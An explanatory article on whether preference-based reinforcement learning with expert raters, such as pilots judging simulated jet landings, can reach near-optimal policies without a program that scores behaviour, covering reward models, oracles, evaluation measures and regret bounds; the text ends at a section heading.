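# Can preference-based reinforcement learning with expert raters reach near-optimal policies in tasks without a synthetic oracle?

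## What is preference-based reinforcement learning, and what does a synthetic oracle do in it?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody has a good formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings and it is unclear how. A person who watches two attempts can still say which went better. A computer can estimate a reward function from enough of these comparisons and train the agent on the estimate.

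Most of the evidence that agents trained on preferences come close to the best possible behaviour comes from benchmark tasks that have a reward function. In those experiments, a program called the synthetic oracle computes the reward of two attempts and picks the higher one. It is an open question whether human experts could do the same job in tasks that no program can score, such as flying a jet well.

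### A jet on approach

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, had an agent land a simulated fast jet. Each attempt starts at a random altitude, pitch, roll and sideways offset from which a landing is physically possible, and lasts at most 25 steps of about one second each. At every step, the agent observes the state (the jet's position, attitude, velocity and acceleration relative to the runway) and takes an action (a set of demands for pitch, roll, yaw and thrust). The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. A *trajectory* is the record of all states and actions in one attempt, and a *segment* is a short part of a trajectory, such as the last five seconds of the descent.

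The *reward* is a number for a single step. For the landing task Bewley and colleagues wrote a reward function by hand, and it consists entirely of penalties. Every twenty units of altitude cost the agent 1 point per step, which pushes it to descend. Climbing costs 2 points, straying more than ten units from the centreline costs an extra 1, and touching the ground short of the runway costs 10. Further terms penalise roll, heading error, rapid rotation, g-force and engine thrust. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

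$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \, r(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, every second of the approach counts equally. The landing rewards are all negative, so a return of −40 is better than one of −60. The aim of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the random starting positions and any other randomness.

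### The training loop

A preference-based agent never receives these rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard algorithm that alternates between learning a reward function from a rater's answers and training the policy on that function.

At first, the policy moves the controls more or less at random. The agent flies a batch of approaches, most of them very bad, and the computer stores the trajectories and cuts segments from them.

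Next, the computer chooses which segments to compare. It can draw pairs at random or select the ones likely to be most informative, which makes better use of a person's limited time. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, each on a different sample of the labels, and requested labels for the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse in some tasks.

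The rater watches the two clips and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or no comparison is possible. The computer records the first three as *preference labels* and discards the fourth. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their raters spent three to five seconds on each pair. The system learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Bewley and colleagues compared whole flights.

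The computer then fits a *reward model*, a function (now usually a neural network) that predicts the reward of each step. It adjusts the model until the segments that the rater preferred tend to get higher predicted returns. A label doesn't show which part of a segment led the rater to prefer it, so the computer has to infer this from many labels. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) lists this as a general challenge for methods that compare trajectories.

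Finally, the policy trains on the predicted rewards with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, as if they were real rewards. The rater does not have to watch this training. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, which makes the method practical.

The loop then repeats, because a better policy takes the jet into situations that the early labels did not cover. A reward model fitted to labels of tumbling aircraft has no basis for scoring the last metres before touchdown. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the agent in the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which made for long rallies.

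The first rounds are hard to rate because a pilot comparing two aimless plunges has little reason to prefer either. An algorithm called PEBBLE can help by letting the agent practise reaching many different states before anyone rates it. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts robots on a rough reward function written by an AI model, then switches to learned preferences once progress on that function stalls.

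### From labels to rewards

To fit the reward model, the computer needs an assumption about how returns give rise to labels. Nearly all work in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. For two segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ with returns $R_1$ and $R_2$, the probability that the rater prefers the first is

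$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

If the returns are 3 and 2, the difference is 1 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. With equal returns it is 50%, and with a difference of 5 it is above 99%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

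The probability depends only on the gap between the two returns, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 73%. Labels can therefore never determine the absolute level of the rewards, so Christiano and colleagues rescale the predicted rewards to an average of zero. Bewley and colleagues divide the gap by a "temperature" that sets how error-prone the rater is. At a temperature of 2 the 73% falls to 62%, at 0.5 it rises to 88%, and at 0 the rater always picks the segment with the higher return.

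The fitting procedure searches for the reward model that makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, y \log \hat p + (1-y) \log (1-\hat p) \,\right]$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs and $\hat p$ is the probability, under the current reward model, that the rater prefers the first segment. The label $y$ is 1 if the rater chose the first segment, 0 if she chose the second, and one half for a tie. Suppose the reward model predicts returns of 3 and 2. If the rater did prefer the first segment, the pair adds $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, to the loss. If the rater preferred the second, it adds 1.31, and the next adjustment moves the two predictions closer together or reverses their order.

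The plain formula predicts almost no mistakes when the gap is large, but a rater can press the wrong key even when one jet lands and the other crashes. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. The model is also trained to predict labels accurately, although its purpose is to train a policy, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can make the policy suboptimal.

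Two groups independently introduced the approach in 2011, and it was first used on small problems. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reported that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy for driving a simulated car up a hill and for a simulated course of cancer treatment. Methods of that period mostly assumed that a trajectory's value was a weighted sum of a few features. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with deep neural networks, which let them take on Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Developers of language models later adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues use that term more broadly, to cover corrections, scores and written comments as well as comparisons.

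### What the oracle does

A *synthetic oracle* is a program that takes the place of the human rater. It uses the true reward function to add up the rewards over each of two segments, then labels the one with the higher return as better. In the landing task, it totals the penalties in each clip and picks the clip with the lower total. The learning algorithm receives only the label, just as it would with a human rater. Researchers also call this program a "scripted teacher", while Kaufmann and colleagues use "oracle" for any source of labels, including humans.

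Experimenters must make sure the agent learns about the reward only from the labels. Many benchmark tasks end an attempt early when the robot falls over, and the agent can learn from this alone that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings so that only the labels would guide the agent.

Oracles are attractive mostly for practical reasons. The main experiments of Bewley and colleagues allowed 1,000 comparisons per training run and covered three tasks, three kinds of reward model and ten repeats of each combination. Pilots watching in real time would need about a thousand hours to make all 90,000 comparisons between flights of roughly twenty seconds. An oracle labels each pair instantly and is almost free to use. It is also consistent across runs, so a difference between two algorithms cannot come from rater fatigue. Researchers can also use the reward function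 behind the labels to score the finished policy exactly. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give this as a main reason for simulating the human in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for comparing these algorithms, because researchers have no access to a real person's reward function and so cannot measure an agent's performance against it.

Lee and colleagues also considered a perfect rater unrealistic and built *simulated teachers*, oracles with deliberate flaws. One flips 10% of its labels. Others skip pairs in which both segments are poor, call close pairs equal, or weight the end of a segment more heavily than its beginning. All still start from a known reward function.

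The trouble with this body of evidence is that anyone who can write a synthetic oracle can give its reward function directly to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, without using comparisons. Wu and colleagues observed in October 2026 that many systems and benchmarks still assume a scripted teacher with privileged access to the reward, which conflicts with the purpose of learning from preferences. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this from the start. They measured performance where a reward function existed, and said of the cases without one that "this is the situation where our approach would be practically useful".

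Oracle experiments test whether an algorithm can recover a good policy from comparisons alone when the comparisons are right. If an algorithm does badly under those conditions, there is little reason to spend pilots' time on it. But success is only weak evidence that it would work with human labels. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that people and scripted teachers often disagree, and *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) concludes that the two should not be treated as interchangeable.

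### Raters, and tasks that no program can score

Human raters differ in how much they know about the task. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. That is enough instruction for judging whether a simulated robot is moving forward, and the contractors' labels usually worked only slightly less well than the oracle's. An *expert rater* has trained skill in the domain of the task, such as a fast-jet pilot who rates approaches. Researchers use the word "expert" loosely, and Abdelkareem and colleagues apply it to whoever supplies the preferences. Since about 2024, researchers have also used AI models that process images and text as cheap raters, although Wu and colleagues report that these models often give no answer when two clips look alike.

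The argument for asking experts to compare rather than explain is that some of their knowledge is tacit. Bewley and colleagues argue that experts know good handling when they see it but cannot always put the reasons into words, so even a long interview might not yield a usable formula. They add that this understates what pilots can explain, and that a real application would probably combine comparisons with some rules written by hand. Experts could also demonstrate the task, but a demonstration takes more effort than a comparison, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that agents which learn from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator. Akrour and colleagues had in mind an expert who wants a swarm of robots to behave in a certain way as a group. This expert can neither say what each robot should do nor demonstrate it, and can only rank the results.

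A *task without an oracle* is one for which no program can score behaviour correctly, so labels can only come from judgement. When the penalties listed above define the landing task, they provide an oracle that is correct by definition. But nothing in aviation fixes the ratio between 10 points for an early touchdown and 2 for a climb. Bewley and colleagues spent several hours tuning the reward functions for their tasks until the resulting flights looked reasonable, and described the results as a few among many equally reasonable alternatives. Their central claim is that no unambiguous model of good handling exists: in a pursuit, for instance, experts may agree that quick response trades off against smooth flight but disagree about what smoothness is and how much it matters. Landing as a pilot would judge it is therefore a different task without an oracle, even in the same simulator.

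Some tasks only appear to lack a reward that a program could compute. It may take ten years to find out whether a treatment prolongs a patient's life, or thousands of flights to find out whether a style of landing wears out the undercarriage, but somebody could eventually record these outcomes and a program could score them. In other tasks, the reward function is missing only because nobody has written it. Many real tasks are mixtures, since a program can detect a crash even if it cannot grade the flying that came before. Whether an outcome can be recorded matters most for checking the raters. If outcomes are slow or expensive to obtain, researchers can still collect a few and see whether the experts' preferences predicted them. More time or money would not produce a score for the quality of handling itself, so the pilots' judgement has to serve as both the training signal and the test of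 the result.

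## What would "near-optimal" mean without an oracle, and how could anyone check it?

A policy is near-optimal if its expected return falls only slightly short of the best that any policy could achieve. Researchers call the shortfall *regret*:

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the reward function $r$. If the best possible landing policy averages −40 and the trained policy averages −44, the regret is 4 points. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) calls a policy $\epsilon$-optimal when its regret is at most $\epsilon$. Whether a policy is $\epsilon$-optimal therefore depends on the chosen margin and the reward function.

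A theorist can define regret without knowing the reward function. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) does this by assuming that a true reward exists but is hidden from the learner. Calculating regret in an experiment, however, requires knowing the reward function.

### Measures that need a true reward

Experimenters rarely know the best policy, even when they know the reward function. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes deriving an optimal policy as intractable in its test environments, which have long tasks and continuous states. Experimenters usually substitute an agent trained directly on the true reward for the optimal policy.

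Lee and colleagues calculate the *normalised return* by dividing the preference-trained agent's average return by that of this reference agent. A value of 1 means the two agents do equally well. The ratio makes sense only when returns are positive. In the landing task it would be −44/−40, or 1.1, which looks like an improvement although the agent is worse. Adding 4 points to every step of a 25-step flight would raise both returns by 100 and change the ratio to 56/60, or 0.93, without changing which flights are better.

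Bewley and colleagues avoid this problem with the *oracle regret ratio*, which expresses the loss against the reference agent as a fraction of the loss that a random policy would suffer:

$$\text{ORR} = \frac{J_r(\text{reference}) - J_r(\text{learned})}{J_r(\text{reference}) - J_r(\text{random})}$$

If random flying averages −120, the ratio in the example is 4/80, or 0.05, and adding a constant to the rewards leaves it unchanged. A ratio of 0 means the agent matches the reference, and 1 means it is no better than random. However, the ratio depends on how bad random behaviour is. If random flights averaged −840, the same 4-point loss would give 0.005, so any competent agent looks close to optimal in a task where random policies crash badly.

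The ratio can also be negative. When Bewley and colleagues had an agent chase another jet, the agents trained on neural-network reward models had a median ratio of −0.030, meaning they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest the learned rewards may have been easier to learn from. A ratio of zero therefore means only that an agent matches those trained on the true reward, which may themselves be some way from the optimum.

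Both measures use the true reward to train the reference agent and to score the results. Bewley and colleagues note that such measures would therefore mostly be undefined with real human raters.

### Whose optimum?

Without an oracle, a policy could be called near-optimal according to one expert's preferences, the consensus of experts, or the real outcome the task is meant to achieve. A policy can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

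Suppose one instructor labels every pair of landings. She likes a very soft touchdown, so the policy learns to float along the runway until the wheels barely touch. The policy may be near-optimal by her preferences, but most of her colleagues would rate the same landings lower because they want the jet to touch down firmly near the start of the runway. The air force might care about whether the jet can stop on a short, wet runway, and floating uses up the distance it needs. Conversely, an agent that constantly twitches the controls might stop safely every time and still displease every pilot who watches it.

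The simplest standard to state is that of a single expert. It assumes that her labels come from a reward function in her head, with some errors, and measures a policy's regret under that function. Nobody can observe the function, but if it exists, the regret is well defined.

Consensus requires a rule for combining the preferences of people who disagree. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied language model developers' practice of pooling comparisons from many users and fitting one reward model to all of them. Their goal is high average utility across users, where utility is how much a person values a result on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparisons show which option someone prefers, but pooled comparisons are a poor guide to how strongly people feel.

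Suppose, for example, that on a utility scale from 0 to 1, four pilots in ten value a steep approach at 1 and a shallow one at 0. The other six prefer the shallow approach by 0.5. The steep approach has the higher average utility, by 0.1. If each pilot follows the Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness $\beta$ of 5, the four pick the steep approach 99% of the time, and the six pick the shallow one about 92% of the time. The shallow approach wins about 56% of all comparisons, so a reward model fitted to the pooled labels will favour the shallow approach.

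Gölz and colleagues call the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the utility actually achieved the *distortion*. If each rater supplies one comparison, they prove that every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when $\beta$ is 5. Adding more raters does not remove it. This is a worst case, and a panel of pilots differs from a crowd of anonymous users because each pilot can label many pairs. A researcher could then fit a separate reward model for each pilot, which Bewley and colleagues propose as future work. Averaging those models would still require a common scale. Labels show how consistently a pilot chooses, and a pilot who chooses consistently may not care more about the result. How far apart experts' judgements really are is an empirical matter (see "How well can experts rate behaviour?").

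The real outcome seems the most reliable standard because it does not depend on anyone's taste, but it may measure only part of the task. For example, a low repair bill does not prove that the pilot flew well.

### Several goals and no single score

Experts may also have preferences that no single reward function can represent. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) models goals with a strict, or lexicographic, order of priority, in which the second goal counts only when two options tie on the first. The model treats small differences as ties.

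Preferences of this kind can form a cycle. Suppose three landings are compared on safety first and then smoothness, with scores of (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2), and any difference of less than 1 counts as a tie. The first landing beats the second because they tie on safety and the first is smoother. The second beats the third for the same reason. But the third beats the first because its safety score is 1.2 higher. The numbers come from Hüyük and colleagues, and the landings are added here for illustration. No reward function can represent these preferences, because it would have to score the first landing above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

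Wang and colleagues point out that when preferences form cycles, there may be no optimal policy in the usual sense. They instead use the *von Neumann winner*, a policy that raters prefer at least half the time when it is compared with any other policy. It may have to choose at random among several styles, just as the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time. A von Neumann winner always exists, and because it is defined only in terms of preferences, a panel of raters could test a candidate directly, though only against other policies that somebody has built.

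Hüyük and colleagues tried their method on a simulated course of chemotherapy. The first goal was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count at 5 or above, and the second was to keep the tumour small. They generated 1,000 treatment histories from a simulated clinician who made the best choice half the time and otherwise chose at random. A program then used the two goals to produce 1,000 comparisons, from which the method inferred two ordered reward functions.

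They said they could not feasibly compare the policies' values because there was no single true reward function, so they measured how often one policy's treatment histories would be preferred to another's. The policy trained on two inferred rewards beat the simulated clinician in 71.5% of comparisons, against 65.7% for a policy trained on a single inferred reward and 75.1% for the optimal policy. They called the two-reward policy's performance comparable to the optimum. In direct comparison, the optimal policy won 62% of the time (±16 points over five repeats), which is consistent with anything from near-equality to a clear gap.

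These percentages also came from an oracle, since the program computed them from the two goals it already knew. Tasks without an oracle can use the same form of measurement, because people can supply a preference frequency even when nobody can supply a return.

In the same work, Hüyük and colleagues fitted reward functions to about 2.45 million preferences implied by real liver allocations in the United States. They described each patient by need (how long the patient would survive without a transplant) and benefit (how many days the transplant would add). In a model with two rewards ranked by priority, a difference in need of more than 65 days outweighed any difference in benefit. In a model with a single reward, a one-day difference in need always counted as much as a difference of about 1.6 days in benefit. A policy that reproduced this practice perfectly could still add far fewer days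 of life than the allocation that adds the most.

### Tests that need no score

Christiano and colleagues faced this problem in their experiments on new behaviours. They stated the goal in words, asked a person to judge how well the agent met it, and published videos. This evidence can show that an agent does the task, but not how much better another agent might do.

A more demanding test is a blind comparison with experts. Pilots fly the same approaches as the agent from the same starting positions, and judges compare the recordings without knowing which is which. A win rate of 50% means the judges rate the agent level with those pilots, but it does not show that either is near-optimal, because even the best pilots may have room to improve. Blinding can also fail if the agent has a recognisable style.

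Win rates also count every win the same, regardless of the margin. An agent that lands slightly more smoothly than a pilot on 95 flights and crashes on the other five could win 95% of comparisons. Judges could instead compare sets of a hundred flights, so that the crashes count against the whole set.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, allow for comparisons of this kind in a measure that checks the reward function and not the policy. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* compares a person's ordering of pairs with the ordering that the reward function gives:

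$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only for the person. With 85 agreements, 15 disagreements and no ties, the coefficient is 0.70. In a study with 11 practitioners on a small test problem, participants picked reward functions that produced good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient.

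The coefficient can be calculated without the true reward, but high agreement on pairs does not guarantee a good policy. In the task of following another jet's path, Bewley and colleagues found that their rule-based reward models predicted the direction of preferences more accurately than neural networks did. The agents trained on the rule-based models nevertheless did worse, with a median oracle regret ratio of 0.120, against 0.000 for the networks. Errors on a few pairs near the top of the ranking can affect a policy more than many correct predictions elsewhere.

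Delayed outcomes provide another test when someone can record them, but measuring rare failures takes many trials. Even 3,000 flights without an accident show only that the accident rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

Researchers can also test the procedure on a similar task with a known reward function. The same pilots would use the same screens to label flights in the same simulator, while the researchers kept the reward function hidden from the agent and computed the regret at the end. This tests the whole procedure, including the pilots. Pilots who know the scoring rule would apply it instead of exercising the judgement that the real task requires, but if they don't know it, a poor score may mean only that they wanted something else. Researchers would also still have to assume that the result carries over to the real task.

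### When the same people train and test

Using the same raters for training and testing makes the evidence circular. Suppose they watch each landing from behind the jet, where they can't tell how fast it is sinking. The policy learns to produce landings that look good from behind. When the raters judge the finished agent from the same viewpoint, they approve of these landings even if the jet sinks too fast, because they still can't see the problem.

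The raters' approval of new flights still has some value. If they dislike the flights, the training has failed even by their own standard. If they like them, the policy may be close to what they wanted, but their approval provides no independent evidence about expert consensus or the real outcome.

Checking the policy with a panel that supplied none of the training labels removes the quirks of individual raters, but not errors that the two panels share, such as a habit taught at the same flying school or a blind spot created by the same camera. Showing the new panel the instrument readings, or a different view, would help more than recruiting more people.

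### How many comparisons it takes

A panel may need to make a great many comparisons to detect a small difference. Suppose that the agent's landing is truly better than the pilot's in 52% of pairs, and that researchers want to distinguish this from 50%. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The normal approximation, which NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the American standards institute's statistics handbook, uses for testing proportions, gives

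$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

With $p_0 = 0.50$ and $p_1 = 0.52$, this comes to about 4,900 comparisons, provided that the raters always recognise the better landing.

If they recognise it only 70% of the time, the agent wins when it is better and they are right, or when it is worse and they are wrong. The observed win rate is $0.52 \times 0.7 + 0.48 \times 0.3$, or 50.8%. The gap to be detected shrinks from 2 points to 0.8, and the number of comparisons rises to about 30,660. At 40 seconds per pair, that is roughly 340 hours of watching, against 54 hours for perfect raters. Larger differences are much cheaper to detect:

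| True win rate | Raters always right | Raters right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 30,660 |
| 55% | 780 | 4,900 |
| 60% | 190 | 1,220 |

Showing that the agent is as good as the pilots takes a similar number of comparisons. Finding no significant difference in 300 comparisons proves little, because the margin of error on the win rate is still nearly 6 points. If the two are equally good, it takes about 4,900 perfect comparisons to have an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval will exclude agent win rates below 48%.

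The calculation assumes that raters' mistakes are random and that each comparison is independent. More labels average out random mistakes, but if the raters share a bias, more labels only make the biased result look more certain. The comparisons are also probably not independent when five pilots each judge a thousand pairs, since each pilot applies the same tastes to every pair. To generalise to pilots as a group, the researchers would need more pilots as well as more comparisons.

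## What do the proofs of near-optimality guarantee, and what do they assume about the rater?

Theorists have proved that preference labels can lead to near-optimal policies, and most of their theorems have the same form. Choose a margin $\epsilon$ and an acceptable risk of failure $\delta$. If the rater supplies at least $N$ labels, where $N$ depends on $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

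$$J_r(\hat\pi) \ge \max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - \epsilon$$

The regret is at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 4$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of training runs would produce a landing policy within 4 points of the best one.

Such a theorem doesn't require a program that can compute $r$, so it applies to a pilot as much as to a synthetic oracle if its assumptions hold. The pilot's labels must follow a known noise model applied to the true return, the true reward function must belong to a known class, and the labelled flights must cover the behaviour of good policies.

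### One guarantee in detail

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee of this kind for an algorithm called REGIME. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r_h(s,a) = \phi_h(s,a)^\top \theta_h$. In the landing task, the features $\phi$ might include sink rate and distance from the centreline. The weights $\theta$ are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate them from the labels.

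The algorithm first learns how the jet responds to its controls, which takes many flights but no rater. It then looks for two policies whose average features differ as much as possible in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. If the first pair differed mainly in steepness, the next might differ mainly in roll. The algorithm repeats this search $N$ times and flies each pair once.

The expert labels the $N$ pairs only after that, in one batch. The algorithm fits the weights to the labels by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model and then computes the policy that does best under those weights.

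Leaving aside logarithms, the length of the flight and the bounds on features and weights, the number of labels that suffices grows as

$$N \sim \frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

Halving the permitted regret or doubling the number of features therefore quadruples the number of labels, which does not depend on the number of possible states. An earlier algorithm that Zhan and colleagues use for comparison needed a label for every pair of flights it collected, including those flown only to learn how the environment behaves. REGIME does that learning with unlabeled flights in the simulator, which are easy to collect, and the expert never has to wait for the agent to train.

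The factor $\kappa$ measures how little a label reveals when one flight is much better than the other. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, give its value for the Bradley-Terry model as

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{G} + e^{-G}$$

where $G$ is the largest possible gap between two returns. If the gap is 9 points, the rater picks the worse flight about 12 times in 100,000, and if it is 10 points, about 5 times in 100,000. It takes an enormous number of labels to tell those two rates apart. For $G = 5$, $\kappa$ is about 150, and for $G = 10$ it is about 22,000. Since the bound contains $\kappa^2$, doubling the range of returns from 5 to 10 multiplies it by more than 20,000. On a flight of 25 steps worth up to 1 point each, $\kappa$ is about 72 billion.

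These bounds can't be used to plan a labelling budget, because they cover the worst case and real tasks may need far fewer labels. They also depend heavily on the noise model. Wu and Sun mention an alternative model in which returns lie between 0 and 1 and the probability of preferring one flight to another rises linearly with the difference in their returns. Under that model, $\kappa$ is only 2.

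Zhan and colleagues propose another way to shrink the factor, by having the expert compare two actions at a single moment. The relevant gap is then how much worse one action can make the flight, which is usually much smaller than the gap between whole flights. But the expert has to judge each control input by how the flight would go if the best policy took over afterwards, and few pilots could know that.

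REGIME also has a computational problem. Both Wu and Sun and Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the search for the most informative pair of policies is intractable even in small tasks with a finite list of states. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace it with random draws. In each round, their algorithm draws a set of weights near the current estimate, with a wider spread in directions that the labels leave uncertain. It trains a policy on those weights, and the rater compares one flight by this policy with one by its predecessor. After $T$ rounds the total regret is, with high probability, at most of order

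$$\sqrt{\kappa\, d^3\, T}$$

again leaving out logarithms. The average regret per round thus falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof assumes a reinforcement-learning routine that can find a near-optimal policy for any weights it receives. Such routines exist for some simple classes of task. For a jet, researchers would have to rely on standard deep-learning methods, which often work well but carry no such promise.

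### Random mistakes

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for mistakes between flights of similar quality. Suppose that the rater also presses the wrong key at random, flipping a fraction $e$ of all labels. If she would otherwise prefer the first flight with probability $p$, the recorded label favours it with probability

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

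The flips multiply the distance from 50% by $1-2e$. The number of labels needed to detect a distance is proportional to one over its square, so it grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$. Compared with no flips, that is about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. As long as the rate is below 50%, $q$ is above one half whenever $p$ is, so the better flight still gets the majority of labels in the long run. Random mistakes therefore increase the number of labels needed without changing the optimum.

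This holds only if the learning algorithm allows for the flips. For example, a method by Wang and colleagues keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the labels so far, and consults the rater only about flights on which those functions differ. The rater compares each new flight many times with one fixed baseline flight. The algorithm then infers the reward from the share of wins, using the noise model to account for the flips.

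Suppose a poor landing, the baseline, is worth 0, a decent landing 1 and an excellent one 3. Without flipped preferences, the decent landing beats the baseline 73% of the time and the excellent one does so 95% of the time, and the algorithm recovers their rewards of 1 and 3. If 20% of the preferences are flipped, those shares drop to 64% and 77%. An algorithm that doesn't account for the flips converts them into rewards of about 0.57 and 1.22.

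The estimated rewards still rank the landings correctly, but their proportions are wrong. Suppose that a shallow approach always ends in a decent landing, while a steep one ends in an excellent landing 40% of the time and a poor one 60% of the time. The steep approach has a higher true expected reward, 1.2 compared with 1 for the shallow one. Under the estimated rewards, however, the steep approach is worth 0.49 and the shallow one 0.57, so the algorithm picks the shallow approach and would still do so with more labels.

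Wang and colleagues prove that when the noise model is unknown, the labels may not determine the best policy, even if there are only two candidate noise models. How far real people depart from the standard model is an empirical question (see "Why do people's comparisons differ from an oracle's, and can this be corrected?").

The method also treats repeated answers about the same pair as independent, though a pilot who recognises the pair will probably repeat her earlier answer. Asking many pilots once each would avoid this, but the share of wins would then reflect their differences in taste as well as their mistakes.

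### Mistakes that lean one way

Suppose that approach A is truly worth 10 and approach B is worth 9, but all the raters overvalue B by 2, perhaps because it looks smooth from the camera's position. They therefore value B at 11, and under the Bradley-Terry model they prefer it to A 73% of the time. After 100 comparisons of the two, B will probably be ahead, and after 10,000 it almost certainly will be, so collecting more labels won't correct the error.

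No one could detect the error from the labels alone, because they follow the noise model exactly, and a reward model that values B at 11 will predict the raters' future labels as well as any model could. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees a policy that is near-optimal under the raters' reward function rather than the true one.

How much this costs depends on the size of the error. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value according to the rater, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $b$. Let $\pi^*$ be the truly best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one that the rater values most. The regret splits into three parts:

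$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \left[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\right] + \left[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\right]$$

The outer brackets are at most $b$ each. The middle one is at most zero, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest value according to the rater. The regret is therefore at most $2b$, or $2b + \epsilon$ if training only finds a policy whose value according to the rater is within $\epsilon$ of the highest. More labels can reduce $\epsilon$ but not $b$.

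In the example $b$ is 2, so the bound is 4, while the actual regret is 1. Regret comes close to the bound only if the raters undervalue the best option and overvalue a much worse one. For example, if they valued A at 8 instead of 10 and a rival at 8.1 instead of 6.1, they would choose the rival, with a regret of 3.9. Some errors do no harm. Overvaluing every approach by 2 changes no comparison, and overvaluing C by 5 still leaves it behind A.

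This condition is hard to meet, however. To guarantee a regret below 4 points in the landing task, a pilot's valuation of every policy the agent might learn would have to be accurate to within 2 points, the penalty for one second of climbing. Those policies include styles of flying that no pilot has seen. Nobody can measure $b$ without an oracle.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) models both kinds of error as parts of a rater's competence. A parameter $\beta$ describes how deliberate the rater is. At zero she answers at random, and in the limit of large $\beta$ she always chooses the flight she scores higher. A second parameter, $\lambda$, describes how close her reward function is to the true one. An expert has high values of both. The regret bound tightens as the rater becomes more expert, and in two small simulated tasks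 regret fell as either parameter rose.

The bound also tends to zero as the agent collects more labels, even for a rater with limited knowledge. This result is hard to reconcile with the example of the three approaches if the rater's mistaken weights stay the same from one label to the next.

### Why a perfectly consistent rater is not enough

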